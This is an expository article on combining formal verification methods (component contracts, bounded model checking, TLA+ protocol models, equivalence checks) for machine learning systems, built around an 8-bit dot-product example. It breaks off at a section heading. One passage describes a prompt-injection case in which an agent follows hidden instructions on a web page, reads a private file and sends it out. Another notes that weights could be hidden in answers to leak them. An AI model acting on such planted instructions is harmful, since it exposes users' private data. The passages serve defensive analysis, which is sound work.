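# Combining formal verification methods at several abstraction levels for machine learning systems

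## What is being verified, and the five kinds of check

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually found or checked by software, to establish that a system meets a precise statement of what it must do. Chip designers use it routinely, and aircraft makers use it on flight software. Machine learning systems are harder to verify, partly because they combine a trained network, the code that runs it, and the surrounding machine or organisation. No single technique handles all of these well. Combining methods at several abstraction levels means checking each part with a technique that suits it, then joining the results into a claim about the whole system. An abstraction level is the description of the system on which a check operates, such as a component diagram, source code, a trained network, a compiled program or a live execution.

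### The parts of a machine learning system

The central component is the trained network, which consists of a fixed set of learned numbers, called weights, and the sequence of operations that applies them to an input. Numerical kernels carry out those operations. Each kernel is a low-level routine, often running on a GPU, that computes one thing, such as a matrix product. A compiler turns the network's computation graph (the operations and the data flowing between them) into machine instructions, merging and reordering steps for speed. Serving software receives requests, groups them into batches, keeps intermediate results in memory and, for a language model, picks each next word from the probabilities the network computes. All of these components operate within a surrounding system and physical environment, which include sensors, motors, other programs, users and weather.

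Faults occur throughout the software. In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 70 resolved "silent errors", which worsen answers without causing a crash or warning, in vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for serving language models. They traced 30.6% of the errors to the serving framework, 25.5% to the code that defines the network's architecture and settings, 24.5% to kernels and 19.4% to numerical precision. One error cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on a standard benchmark by nearly 30%, and developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found a misused attention setting. None of the four categories concerns the learned weights, partly because the study covered only bugs in serving frameworks, but a flawless proof about the weights would still have caught none of these errors. The two frameworks are not unusual. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference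 Engines* (2025) classifies 929 bugs from five such programs and reports similar patterns of symptoms and causes across all five.

### A running example: the 8-bit dot product

One small calculation contains many of the same difficulties. To save memory and time, engineers often store a network's numbers as 8-bit integers. The basic operation is then a dot product,

y = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ,

where each activation xᵢ is an unsigned 8-bit number (0 to 255), each weight wᵢ is a signed 8-bit number (−128 to 127), and the program adds up the products in a signed 32-bit accumulator. Suppose there are two versions of the code: a plain reference version that loops over the terms one at a time, and a fast version built on vector instructions, which process many terms at once. The example is an illustration and not a reported verification project, but the number formats are real, and so is the trap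 in the fast version.

Intel's *Nuances of int8 Computations*, part of the manual for its neural network library, describes how int8 arithmetic can give wrong results on older Intel processors. The fast instruction sequence on these processors first adds neighbouring products in pairs and stores each sum as a signed 16-bit number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Larger sums saturate, meaning that the processor clips them to that limit. With two activations of 255 and two weights of 127, the correct sum is 64,770, but the fast code returns 32,767. A newer instruction computes the sum exactly.

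The two claims to establish are that the accumulator never overflows and that the two versions agree. For integers, agreement means that both versions return the same number for every input.

Both claims are true only under certain conditions. The largest possible product, ignoring sign, is 255 × 128 = 32,640, and the accumulator holds values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. So up to 65,793 terms are safe whatever their values, but with 65,794 terms there is an input that overflows (every activation 255, every weight −128). The register must hold every partial sum as well as the final answer, as *Quantized Neural Networks for Low-Precision Accumulation with Guaranteed Overflow Avoidance* (2023) points out. Bounding the sum of |xᵢ||wᵢ| ensures this, because no partial sum can exceed that total in magnitude, whatever order the code adds the terms in.

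Agreement fails on the older processors unless the inputs stay in a narrower range. If activations never exceed 127, the sum of two products is at most 32,512 in magnitude and nothing saturates. Intel leaves this to the user. The fast kernel's correctness therefore depends on a decision made outside the kernel about how to convert the network's numbers to integers.

### Specification, model, soundness and trusted base

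Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property. The verifier outputs yes or no, and usually supports a no with a counterexample, a concrete input or run that violates the property. "Model" here means a mathematical description of the system or environment, not the trained network, which machine learning engineers also call a model. A specification is a precise statement of what the system or a part of it must do, and a property is a single checkable statement of that kind. For example, "the accumulator never overflows for n up to 65,793" is a property, and the activations 255, 255 with the weights 127, 127 are a counterexample to the unconditional claim that the two versions agree.

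Much of what networks do is harder to specify than a dot product. Seshia and colleagues ask how to specify the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects, and suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from everything around it. This is one reason why checking the network alone rarely answers the question people care about.

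A method is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold in the model it examines. That model may differ from the program that runs. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) notes that some tools are sound only for an idealised version of the program that uses exact real numbers instead of rounded ones, or only under assumptions that someone has to check by other means. A sound tool may also raise false alarms, rejecting a program that is correct.

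The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a result to hold but that the proof does not check. It typically includes the compiler, the hardware and the verification tool. A blog post from April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, gives an example. Its author had an AI agent attack a data-compression program whose core had machine-checked proofs in Lean, a language and proof assistant (software in which people write proofs and a small program, the kernel, checks them). In 105 million runs on malformed inputs, the agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it did find a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program relies on, and a crash in an unverified file parser.

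The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a kernel bug that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted. According to Openwall (2026), someone had used the bug days earlier to publish a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Both the kernel and a separately written checker had accepted it. Such an exploit takes deliberate effort, so it matters most when proofs come from an untrusted source.

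### Why testing cannot cover all inputs

With one term, the dot product has 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all in an instant. Two terms give about 4.3 billion inputs, which is still feasible to test. Four terms give 2⁶⁴, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second. Dot products in real networks often have hundreds or thousands of terms.

Whether sampling finds a bug depends on the inputs sampled. The older fast kernel saturates on roughly one pair of terms in thirty when the bytes are uniformly random, so a random test would expose that bug almost at once. But a test set drawn from a network with small weights might never expose it, leaving the bug undetected until someone deployed a different network.

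Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that degraded the answers of its Claude models in August and September 2025: a routing error that sent requests to the wrong servers, a server misconfiguration, and a compiler bug in the step that picks likely next words. In the worst hour, the routing error affected 16% of requests to one model. The company's benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial deployments did not capture the degradation that users were reporting. The compiler bug appeared only for certain batch sizes and configurations, and it also depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

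Testing has one advantage over most proofs because it runs the real compiled program on the real hardware. A proof about source code has to assume that the compiler and hardware work correctly.

### The five checks

The table below lists five kinds of check. The contract in the first row states what a component may assume about its inputs and surroundings and what it guarantees in return.

| Check | Object examined | What the result ranges over | What a pass means | What a failure delivers |
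|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture contracts | A diagram of components, each with a contract | All designs that the contracts allow | If every component keeps its contract, the system property follows | A scenario that respects every contract and still breaks the system property |
| Bounded model checking | Source code, up to a fixed number of steps k or a fixed size | All inputs, up to k steps | No violation exists within the bound; longer runs remain open | A concrete input and the steps that lead to the violation |
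| Unbounded proof | Code, or the equations of a trained network | All inputs in a stated region and all steps | The property holds everywhere in the model | A proof step that does not go through, sometimes with a counterexample, sometimes a false alarm |
| Equivalence checking | Two versions of the same computation | All permitted inputs to the pair | The versions give the same result in a stated sense of "same"; both may be wrong | An input on which they differ, or an unproved match |
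| Runtime assertions | The live execution | This run only | The tested conditions held at the points tested | A detected violation, in time for a planned response if the test comes early enough |

The five checks establish different things, so they can't be ranked from the runtime assertion up to the unbounded proof. In the dot product example, an unbounded proof that the reference loop never overflows does not cover the vector code. An equivalence check connects the two, but on older processors it succeeds only if activations stay at or below 127. That depends on live data, which an assertion can test on every call. The architecture contract records which component must keep the kernel's activations in that range. If an engineer has just written the fast version and got it wrong, bounded model checking with n = 2 is probably the most useful check, because it returns the input bytes that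 cause the error.

There is also a theoretical reason to have several kinds of check. Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, implies that no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct. Urban and Miné explain that every tool must therefore lack full automation, generality, or the ability to avoid false alarms. Bounded model checking doesn't cover runs longer than its bound, and proof assistants are much less automated.

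Urban and Miné also describe avionics software, where engineers already use tools that depend on one another in this way. Frama-C proves that individual C functions meet their contracts, assuming that arithmetic does not overflow and pointers are valid. Astrée, which analyses the whole program automatically, proves both assumptions but does not check the contracts. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, guarantees that the binary behaves like the source if the source has no undefined behaviour, a condition that Astrée also establishes. Ranking the three by strength would be pointless, because each provides a guarantee that the other two do not.

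Recent work on language models follows the same pattern. *LARK* (2026) is an equivalence checker that proves in Lean that a GPU kernel matches its reference program, assuming exact arithmetic rather than the hardware's rounded arithmetic. *Vosti* (2026), a language-model server, uses one verifier for its scheduling and memory code and another for its kernels.

### Where the idea came from, and what researchers use

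Combining verification methods for learning and autonomous systems developed in robotics and aerospace. Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018), in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, argued that only a combination of formal methods would be enough for robots. A companion survey by Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2018), *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, found testing and simulation insufficient by themselves for certification. Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, tried the combination on a simulated Mars rover. How to combine the separate results remained future work, and Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, still list it as an open question.

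For machine learning in particular, the best count of what researchers do comes from Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*. Their systematic review began with 916 search results from 2020 to mid-2025 and kept 46 studies. Eighteen of the 46 discuss the limits of traditional testing. By main method, the studies divide as follows:

- 12 compute the range of outputs a network can reach from a given range of inputs
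- 11 use SMT solvers, programs that decide whether logical formulas over numbers, bit patterns and arrays can be satisfied
- 9 use model checking, which explores the states of a model exhaustively or, in some of these studies, by sampling
- 7 monitor the system as it runs
- 4 use integer or linear programming
- 3 use other methods, one study each

So 27 of the 46 studies mainly analyze the equations of a network or a learned controller. The other kinds of check are rare. Only two studies use bounded model checking, and one compares a network with its low-precision version, the closest match in the set to the dot product's second claim. One study, by Cofer and colleagues in 2022, combines levels. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system containing a neural network, it uses architecture contracts, machine-checked proofs of the decision logic, and a runtime monitor that can switch to a safe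 backup flight plan. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest such hybrid methods as a direction for future research. They also found that the studies cover small or medium-sized networks, and that only seven explicitly discuss their limitations.

Their list of application areas does not include numerical kernels, compilers or serving software. This is partly because the search covered only four digital libraries, left out preprints and security papers, and required each paper to mention testing or traditional verification. It also stopped in June 2025, before *LARK* and *Vosti* appeared.

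## Checking the architecture through component contracts

Engineers can check a design before anyone writes the code. They describe the system as a set of connected components and give each one a contract. A tool then tries to prove that the components' guarantees together imply the requirement on the whole system. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares such contracts to component datasheets. A circuit designer relies on a chip's datasheet without studying how the manufacturer made the chip, and a contract check similarly relies on a software component's contract without examining its implementation.

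This keeps the proofs small, because the tool handles a few formulas for each component and never examines its code. Someone must therefore establish by other means that each component satisfies its contract.

### The assume-guarantee rule

The simplest form of the reasoning, which *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) applies to systems containing neural networks, involves two components, M₁ and M₂, and a system property P. The verifier chooses an assumption A and proves two statements:

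M₁ ⊨ A → P

M₂ ⊨ A

Suppose component M₁ satisfies property P whenever assumption A holds, and component M₂ always satisfies A. Then the two components running together satisfy P, written M₁ ∥ M₂ ⊨ P, where ⊨ means "satisfies". The proof for each component doesn't involve the inner workings of the other. The hard part is choosing A, which must be strong enough to prove that M₁ satisfies P but weak enough that M₂ can satisfy it.

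In the running example, M₁ is the fast dot-product kernel on a newer processor and M₂ is the model loader, which reads a trained network from disk. The system requirement is that every dot product equals the exact integer sum. The contracts are:

- **Loader:** assumes nothing, and guarantees that the longest dot product in the network has d ≤ 14,336 terms.
- **Kernel:** assumes n ≤ 65,793, the length up to which the 32-bit accumulator cannot overflow, and guarantees that its result is the exact sum.

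The check then takes three steps.

1. The loader assumes nothing, so the tool has nothing to prove about the loader's inputs.
2. The kernel receives its lengths from the loader, so n ≤ d. An SMT solver searches for numbers that satisfy d ≤ 14,336, n ≤ d and n > 65,793 all at once. None exist, so the kernel's assumption always holds.
3. Because the assumption holds, the kernel's guarantee applies, and that guarantee is the system requirement.

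The same design fails on an older processor, where the kernel needs a second assumption, that no activation exceeds 127. If the component that converts activations to integers guarantees only the range 0 to 255, the solver returns a counterexample such as an activation of 200. The designer learns of the mismatch without writing or running a kernel.

The contract check passes even if the loader's code breaks the loader's guarantee. Suppose the code compares 14,336 with the main size field in the model file, but one layer has its own, larger size that the code never reads. If that layer has 20,000 terms, the guarantee is false, but the kernel still computes the sum correctly because it can handle up to 65,793 terms. With 65,794 terms, activations of 255 and weights of −128, the true sum is −2,147,516,160. This is too low for the accumulator, which wraps around and returns +2,147,451,136.

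*From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) describes a limit of AGREE, a widely used contract checker, which assumes that the lowest-level components satisfy their contracts. Engineers often check this assumption by testing and code review, and a mistake in those checks can make the system-level result wrong. The paper presents an automatic translation of each contract into the language of the component's code, so that a second formal tool can check the code against it.

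### Circular assumptions

Contracts need more care when components feed each other. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of two components, v and w, connected in a loop. Each assumes that its input is positive and guarantees that its output is positive. If both output −1, both assumptions are false, so neither component has broken its contract. We therefore cannot prove that both signals are always positive by using v's guarantee to establish w's assumption and w's guarantee to establish v's.

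AGREE avoids this by putting the components in a fixed order and reasoning forward in time. Let H(F) mean that F has held at every step up to now, and let Z(F) mean that F held at the previous step (at the very first step, Z(F) counts as true). For each component c, the tool proves:

H(system assumptions) ∧ Z(H(guarantees of all components)) ∧ H(guarantees of components earlier in the order than c) → assumptions of c

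It then proves the system requirement:

H(system assumptions) ∧ H(guarantees of all components) → system guarantees

A component may therefore rely on anything that other components guaranteed in earlier steps, but in the current step it may rely only on components that come before it. In the loop of v and w, whichever comes first has no support for its assumption, so the proof correctly fails. If v instead reads w's output from the previous step, with a positive starting value, the proof succeeds. Language-model servers contain a loop with this kind of delay, since each word the model generates becomes part of its next input.

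### A flight control system checked with AGREE

AGREE works on diagrams in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a standard notation for embedded real-time systems. According to *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), the tool translates the diagram and its contracts into Lustre, a language for systems that compute in steps, and passes the result to a model checker backed by an SMT solver. Kind 2 is one such model checker. CoCoSim is a similar tool for designs drawn in Simulink, which is commonly used for control systems.

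Backes and colleagues applied AGREE to a NASA design in which four flight control computers check one another. One system-level guarantee was that the average of the four signals sent to an actuator stays within fixed bounds no matter how many units fail. On a laptop, the tool proved the whole system's contract in 7 seconds and a flight computer's contract in 115 seconds.

The project found several faults in the requirements:

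- A rule for combining four sensor readings covered the cases where their spread was below or above a tolerance, but not the case where it was exactly equal.
- One requirement set an actuator's gain to 0 if the actuator command had failed, and another set it to 1 if a data link had failed. Both failures can happen together.
- A table specifying how to select sensor values contradicted a written requirement. The domain experts decided that the table was right and changed the requirement.

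The engineers who wrote the requirements and those who formalised them had all missed the conflict over the gain. AGREE found it through a separate realizability analysis, which checks whether some component could obey a contract for every permitted input. Without this analysis, the system-level proof can succeed for a component that nobody can build, because contradictory guarantees imply any conclusion.

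Some requirements were too vague to formalise. One stated that the system "shall detect and mitigate" faults, and others referred to a pilot's subjective rating of the aircraft's handling. The team replaced these with narrower properties, such as the bound on the average signal. That bound is necessary for good handling but does not ensure it, so the proof establishes less than the original requirement. The analysis also assumed that all components advance on the same clock, which the system's designers considered reasonable for this aircraft.

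### Protocols and the order of events

A model with a shared clock poorly describes a large AI service, where messages arrive in any order and machines fail midway through a task. For such designs, engineers more often use TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of variables and the actions that can change them. *Intro to TLA+ for the LLM Era* explains that a specification states which actions are possible at each point without choosing among them, and the model checker explores them all. The usual checker, TLC, tests whether the required invariants hold in every reachable state, or in every state up to some depth.

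Suppose a server has two free blocks of cache memory, and two requests each need both blocks to finish. Each request takes one block at a time and returns both when it is done. If the first request takes both blocks, it finishes and the second can follow, but if each takes one, both wait forever. TLC would report this deadlock and the two steps that lead to it. A test in which the first request always arrives slightly earlier would never reveal it, nor would contracts on the numbers passed between components, because every component computes correctly. NVIDIA's *Known Issues and Mitigations* lists a similar fault in TensorRT-LLM, its software for serving language models. In a mode that splits the work between different groups of machines, workers can hang when cache space runs out after sustained heavy traffic, and they must then be restarted.

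Alloy and Event-B are two other notations that serve a similar purpose. Alloy describes objects and the relations between them, and its analyser searches all arrangements up to a chosen size. Event-B uses proof instead of search. According to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), an Event-B model consists of contexts, which hold the constants and axioms, and machines, which hold the changing state and its events. Its tool, Rodin, proves most of the required facts automatically and leaves some to the user. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) applies Event-B to the safety architecture of a self-driving vehicle. The engineer begins with an abstract machine, proves that every event preserves the invariants, and adds detail in stages. Each detailed event may occur only in situations where its abstract counterpart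 could. Unlike results from TLC or Alloy, these results don't depend on keeping the number of components small.

Protocol models usually leave out arithmetic, so they would not be a natural place to look for the kernel's overflow. They can also hide the fault an engineer is looking for. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes a model of an Amazon Web Services outage caused by the timing of updates to network address records. The first TLA+ version treated the program that applies new records as doing all its work in one indivisible step, so the fault could not appear. It appeared once the modeller split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up old plans.

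A model can also describe the wrong system. In SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+*, researchers asked Claude to model the part of Etcd, a widely used database, that keeps copies of its data consistent. The resulting model passed the checker, but it largely reproduced the published protocol, Raft, and included little that was specific to Etcd. To address this problem, the same team later built *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents write a TLA+ model from a program's code, record what the program does when it runs, and check that the model allows each recorded run. This check, called trace validation, catches a model that forbids something the program does, but only if the program did it in a recorded run.

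*Specula* found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, 200 of them through model checking. The systems were general infrastructure such as databases and threading libraries, but machine learning software depends on much of the same kind of code. One bug was a deadlock, at least five years old, in libgomp, a library that runs program loops in parallel. For violations that the model checker TLC found by exhaustive search, the median path from the starting state was nine steps. This is some evidence that small models are enough to expose many protocol faults, though they can't rule out faults that take more steps to reach.

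### How a neural network enters the model

Neither AGREE nor TLC can take in a network with billions of weights, so the designer must put something simpler in its place. One option is an assumed contract, for example that a car's perception network estimates the distance to an obstacle to within one metre. A strong system-level claim can then follow, but someone has to show that the network keeps the contract, and for many tasks nobody can even write it down. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) works in the opposite direction. It analyses the rest of the system first and computes the weakest assumption on the network's outputs that keeps the system safe. Engineers can then use that assumption to monitor, train or test the network. (A later section covers how to split a proof between a network and its environment.)

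The other common choice is to let the network output anything. The proof then covers every possible network, so it remains valid after the owner retrains or replaces the model, but it cannot establish anything about the quality of the network's answers. The system must also be safe even when the network gives the worst possible answer at the worst moment. For the car, this usually means adding a separate component that can brake regardless of what the network reports.

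Even a component modeled as doing "anything" can usually do only what the designer listed. For example, if the model of a cloud service includes only success and timeout, the proof does not cover a reply that arrives on time but is corrupted.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) takes a statistical approach. It uses recorded sensor data to estimate how often a perception network gives each output for each true state of the world, separately for each environment condition. It then combines these estimates with models of the controller and vehicle to build a Markov chain, a model in which each step has a known probability, and calculates the probability of reaching an error state. This approach gives more information than either of the other options about a network that is useful despite its errors, but the result depends on how well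 the recorded data match the conditions of use.

### Faults found in AI services and agents

*Specifying a multimodal AI orchestrator in TLA+ before implementation* (Mirzenco, 2026) describes a commercial service that coordinates several outside AI models to produce text, images and video. The team wrote the specification before the code and treated each AI model as a component that could return any of a set of outcomes. TLC explored about 58,000 states for the server side and 30,000 for the user interface, and found three serious faults. A video task could restart while the original was still running. Raising the retry limit from two to three caused the system to drop the finished video, for which the customer would still have paid. Internal storage identifiers could leak into the data sent to an outside AI model. The simple representation of the AI models was enough to find these faults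 because none of them depends on what the models generate.

Groups of language-model agents that share files and exchange messages have similar problems. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) had Claude design coordination protocols for 48 tasks and checked them with TLC. The protocol models represented each agent decision as an either/or branch, and TLC explored both sides. Thirty designs passed at the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after Claude used the counterexamples to repair them one to four times. Of the 29 repairs, 20 addressed deadlocks. In one recurring pattern, a failed tool call made an agent send an extra message, which went unread because the coordinating agent stopped after receiving the expected number.

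The checked protocols also worked better in practice. Xia and colleagues compared designs that had passed TLC with designs that had not, on 15 tasks with the same runtime software. With the checked designs, 14.1% of runs ended in deadlock or endless unproductive activity, compared with 31.1% for the unchecked designs. These failures still occurred because the proof assumes that every agent follows its protocol, but the agents received the steps only as written instructions. The runtime software blocked messages on undeclared channels but did not enforce the order of steps. If an agent departs from that order, the model's freedom from deadlock no longer applies to the running system, as with the loader whose guarantee was false.

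Sometimes no component's contract contains the necessary guarantee. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an agent connected to two tool servers, one that fetches web pages and one that reads files. A malicious page contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them, reads a private file through the second server, and sends its contents out through the first. Each action is legitimate on its own, and neither server is responsible for enforcing the rule that text from the web must not authorise reading a file and sending it elsewhere.

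Zheng and colleagues modelled five agent communication protocols in TLA+ and then combined them in pairs. More than two thirds of the security properties they checked on these pairs had a counterexample. The researchers wrote many of these properties themselves, so a counterexample often means that the protocols leave something unregulated rather than that a product violates its specification. The models also allowed at most 12 operations in a run. That is enough to demonstrate an attack, but a property that passed could still fail in a longer run.

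### RAND's secure inference data centres

A designer can also choose an architecture that needs fewer assumptions. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that run trained AI models and could withstand attempts by the most capable state-backed attackers to steal a model's weights or tamper with the model. The design divides the facility into strictly separated partitions connected by data diodes, hardware devices that pass data in only one direction. Formally verified protocols govern exchanges between partitions.

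In contract terms, a diode guarantees that nothing on its receiving side can send data back through it. A proof can rely on this guarantee without assuming anything about the software at either end. However, a diode controls only the direction of data, and a facility that answers questions needs an outgoing path. An attacker who controls the software might hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. The protocol on the outgoing path must therefore limit what can pass, which makes it a natural target for formal verification. The contracts would also have to cover routes that don't appear on a network diagram, such as staff carrying storage devices out of the facility.

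The slides *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describe a process for arriving at such a design. It starts from the losses the owner wants to prevent, removes unnecessary steps and features, and only then defines what each controller must do. Comer and Young chose intermittent service that tolerates delays, fixed software with no networking, custom equipment, restricted physical inputs and minimal staff on site. Each choice removes a connection or a source of change that would otherwise need a contract. Fixed software also helps verification because there are no updates to invalidate a proof.

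The same restrictions make the facility unsuitable for most commercial services, which need constant connections and frequent updates. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND considers the necessary technology ready and proposes detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

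## Bounded model checking of the code

A contract check assumes that each component meets its guarantee. Bounded model checking examines the component's code to see whether it does. It translates a program and a property into a logical formula whose solutions are exactly the executions that violate the property within a fixed number of steps. A solver then searches for a solution, covering every permitted input at once but only executions up to that number of steps.

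### The formula

The method dates from 1999. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003), in *Bounded Model Checking*, describe it for systems that move from state to state, such as circuits and protocols. A state s records the value of every variable at one moment. For a bound of k steps, the formula is:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ ¬P(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ))

I(s₀) requires s₀ to be a permitted starting state. The transition relation T is true of two states if the system can move from the first to the second in one step. The k copies of T require the states to form a possible run. The part in brackets requires the property P to fail in at least one of those states.

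The formula goes to an SMT solver or to a SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false variables. If the formula has a solution, that solution is a counterexample giving the value of every variable at every step. If it has none, no run of up to k steps violates P, but a longer run might.

Biere and colleagues illustrate bounded model checking with two processes that must never use a shared resource at the same time. Two bits describe the state, one for each process, and the system starts at 00. From there either process can enter (01 or 10) and then leave. If a fault also allows a move from 10 to 11, the formula for k = 1 step has no solution, because one step reaches only 01 or 10. With k = 2, the solver returns the run 00, 10, 11.

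### From program to formula

CBMC and ESBMC apply bounded model checking to C programs. Kani applies it to Rust programs by translating them into the form that CBMC reads. The program and the rules of its language define the transition relation, so users of these tools don't have to write one by hand.

The tool first unrolls each loop, replacing it with a fixed number of copies of its body. It then gives a variable a new name at every assignment, which turns the program into a set of equations. The reference version of the dot product becomes sum₁ = x₁w₁, sum₂ = sum₁ + x₂w₂, and so on. Each variable has the same number of bits as in the real program, so the equations follow machine arithmetic, including overflow.

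Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023), in *The C Bounded Model Checker*, run CBMC on a function that computes absolute values by negating negative numbers. CBMC finds that negating −2,147,483,648 causes an overflow, because the largest 32-bit signed integer is 2,147,483,647. Their first run had reported success only because the code contained no assertions and the overflow check was off, which left CBMC with nothing to verify.

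Unrolling can cut a loop short. To detect this, the tool can add an unwinding assertion after the last copy, which checks that the loop has finished and fails if some input would keep it running. For a binary search of a 16-element array, Kroening and colleagues set the limit to six and the assertion passes, which proves that no search exceeds that limit. The assertion fails with any lower limit. Engineers can also leave the assertion out and just look for bugs. In another example, a faulty locking program passes with a limit of one but fails with a limit of two.

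### The dot product up to 64 terms

To check a single function, an engineer writes a proof harness. This is a short program that resembles a unit test but leaves the inputs open instead of choosing particular values. A harness for the reference dot product could do the following:

1. Let n be any whole number, and assume n ≤ 64.
2. Fill the arrays x and w with n arbitrary bytes each.
3. Call the dot product, with the overflow check on.

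The check finds no overflow. For n = 64 alone, it covers 2¹⁰²⁴ inputs, far more than testing could cover. Simple arithmetic confirms the result, since 64 terms add up to at most 64 × 32,640 = 2,088,960 in magnitude, less than a thousandth of what the accumulator can hold.

The code can still overflow on the 65,794-term input described earlier, in which every activation is 255 and every weight is −128. A random test at this length would almost certainly miss the overflow, because random bytes usually give a total of only a few million. The bounded check misses it because 64 terms cannot add up to a large enough sum.

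The unwinding assertion passes here because the harness assumes that n is at most 64, and 64 copies of the loop are enough for those inputs. If the engineer removed the assumption and kept the 64 copies, the assertion would fail, showing that longer runs exist. Cook, Delmas and colleagues note in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* that harnesses may restrict input sizes in this way to make unwinding assertions pass, and that the proof then covers only those sizes. The assumption is visible in the harness, but a reader who sees only the word "successful" will not know about it.

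A small bound works much better for some other faults in the example. The fast version can saturate on older processors with only two terms. The faulty model loader from the previous section checks the main size field but ignores a layer's own size, so it fails on a file with a single layer. A harness that fills both fields with arbitrary numbers would expose this fault.

### When a bounded result becomes a full one

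For every finite system and property, there is a number of steps called the completeness threshold. If a search up to that many steps finds no violation, none exists. For a property that must hold in every state, Biere and colleagues show that it is enough to search up to the reachability diameter, the smallest number of steps within which the system can reach all its reachable states.

The diameter is hard to compute, so they also propose using the length of the longest run that never repeats a state, which a SAT solver can find. This length is always large enough but can be far too large. If every state can move directly to every other, the diameter is 1, while the longest run without repetition visits all the states. Finding the smallest threshold is in general as hard as checking the system without a bound, according to *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software*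 (2024).

The threshold depends on the property as well as the code. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* (2023) derives thresholds for array sizes from the structure of a program. In one example, checking memory safety for only array size 2 gives the same guarantee as checking every size. The dot product probably behaves similarly for memory errors, since a loop that reads one element too many already does so when n = 1. For overflow, the dot product's smallest threshold is 65,794 if n has no limit.

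If the loader's guarantee of at most 14,336 terms holds, unrolling the loop 14,336 times gives a complete result for the network. But reaching a known bound may still take too much computation. In *Kani*, Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tried to verify a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers. Its loop runs at most 93 times, so a limit of 94 is enough, yet the check did not finish within an hour. The dot product's additions may be easier for a solver than repeated division, but 14,336 multiplications in one formula would probably still be too many. A loop invariant, covered in the next section, avoids the unrolling.

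Repeated calls increase verification time because the tool unrolls a function's loops again at every call. In *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this with a function that, much like the dot product, loops over an array and computes a sum. It limits each number to a given range and adds the numbers up. With 10 calls, ESBMC took 42.0 seconds for arrays of 10 numbers and exceeded two minutes for arrays of 20.

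Wang and colleagues reduced the 42.0 seconds to 1.8 by giving the function a contract. ESBMC checks the function against the contract once, then uses the contract in place of the code at each call. These contracts resemble the ones in an architecture diagram, except that the tool verifies them against the implementation. If a contract guarantees less than the code does, the tool may raise a false alarm, but it won't miss a violation that full unrolling to the same bound would find. The check of the function itself is still bounded, so the result is unconditional only if the unwinding assertions pass.

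### Harnesses that exclude too much

Limiting the size of the input weakens a harness. A worse mistake is to write an assumption that no input satisfies, because every property then passes with no runs left to check. Between these extremes, an assumption can leave some runs but exclude the ones that matter.

*Do Unit Proofs Work?* (Amusuo, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case in FreeRTOS, a widely used operating system for small devices. The project's own harness for processing network packets fixed the packet length at an invalid value, so CBMC examined only 10.76% of the code the harness was supposed to cover. A harness for reading replies from name servers reached 5.75%.

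Measuring coverage exposes errors like these, but it doesn't show that a bound is high enough. Amusuo and colleagues wrote 73 harnesses for functions in four embedded operating systems and then put 89 known memory defects back into the code. The people writing the harnesses knew which functions to check but not what the defects were. The results for the 89 defects were:

- The harnesses exposed 66 as first written.
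- Five more appeared after the researchers raised a limit on loops or string lengths, and three after they included more source files.
- Fifteen stayed hidden, ten of them because CBMC ran out of memory.

The harnesses also found 19 previously unknown defects. Most of the five defects that needed higher limits involved copying a string into a fixed-size buffer. The researchers raised a loop's limit only if some line of code had not yet run. A copying loop runs all its lines on the first pass, long before the buffer is full, so they had no reason to raise its limit. This approach would also miss the overflow in the dot product, since a single term already runs every line.

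Kani has a command for testing whether a harness allows a particular situation. Kani's *Cover statement* gives an example in which a harness assumes that a list has fewer than five elements, and the command shows that a list of five can never occur. In the dot product harness, the same command with n = 65 would reveal the size limit. The command only helps if the engineer thinks to check the missing case.

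### Kani and the Rust standard library

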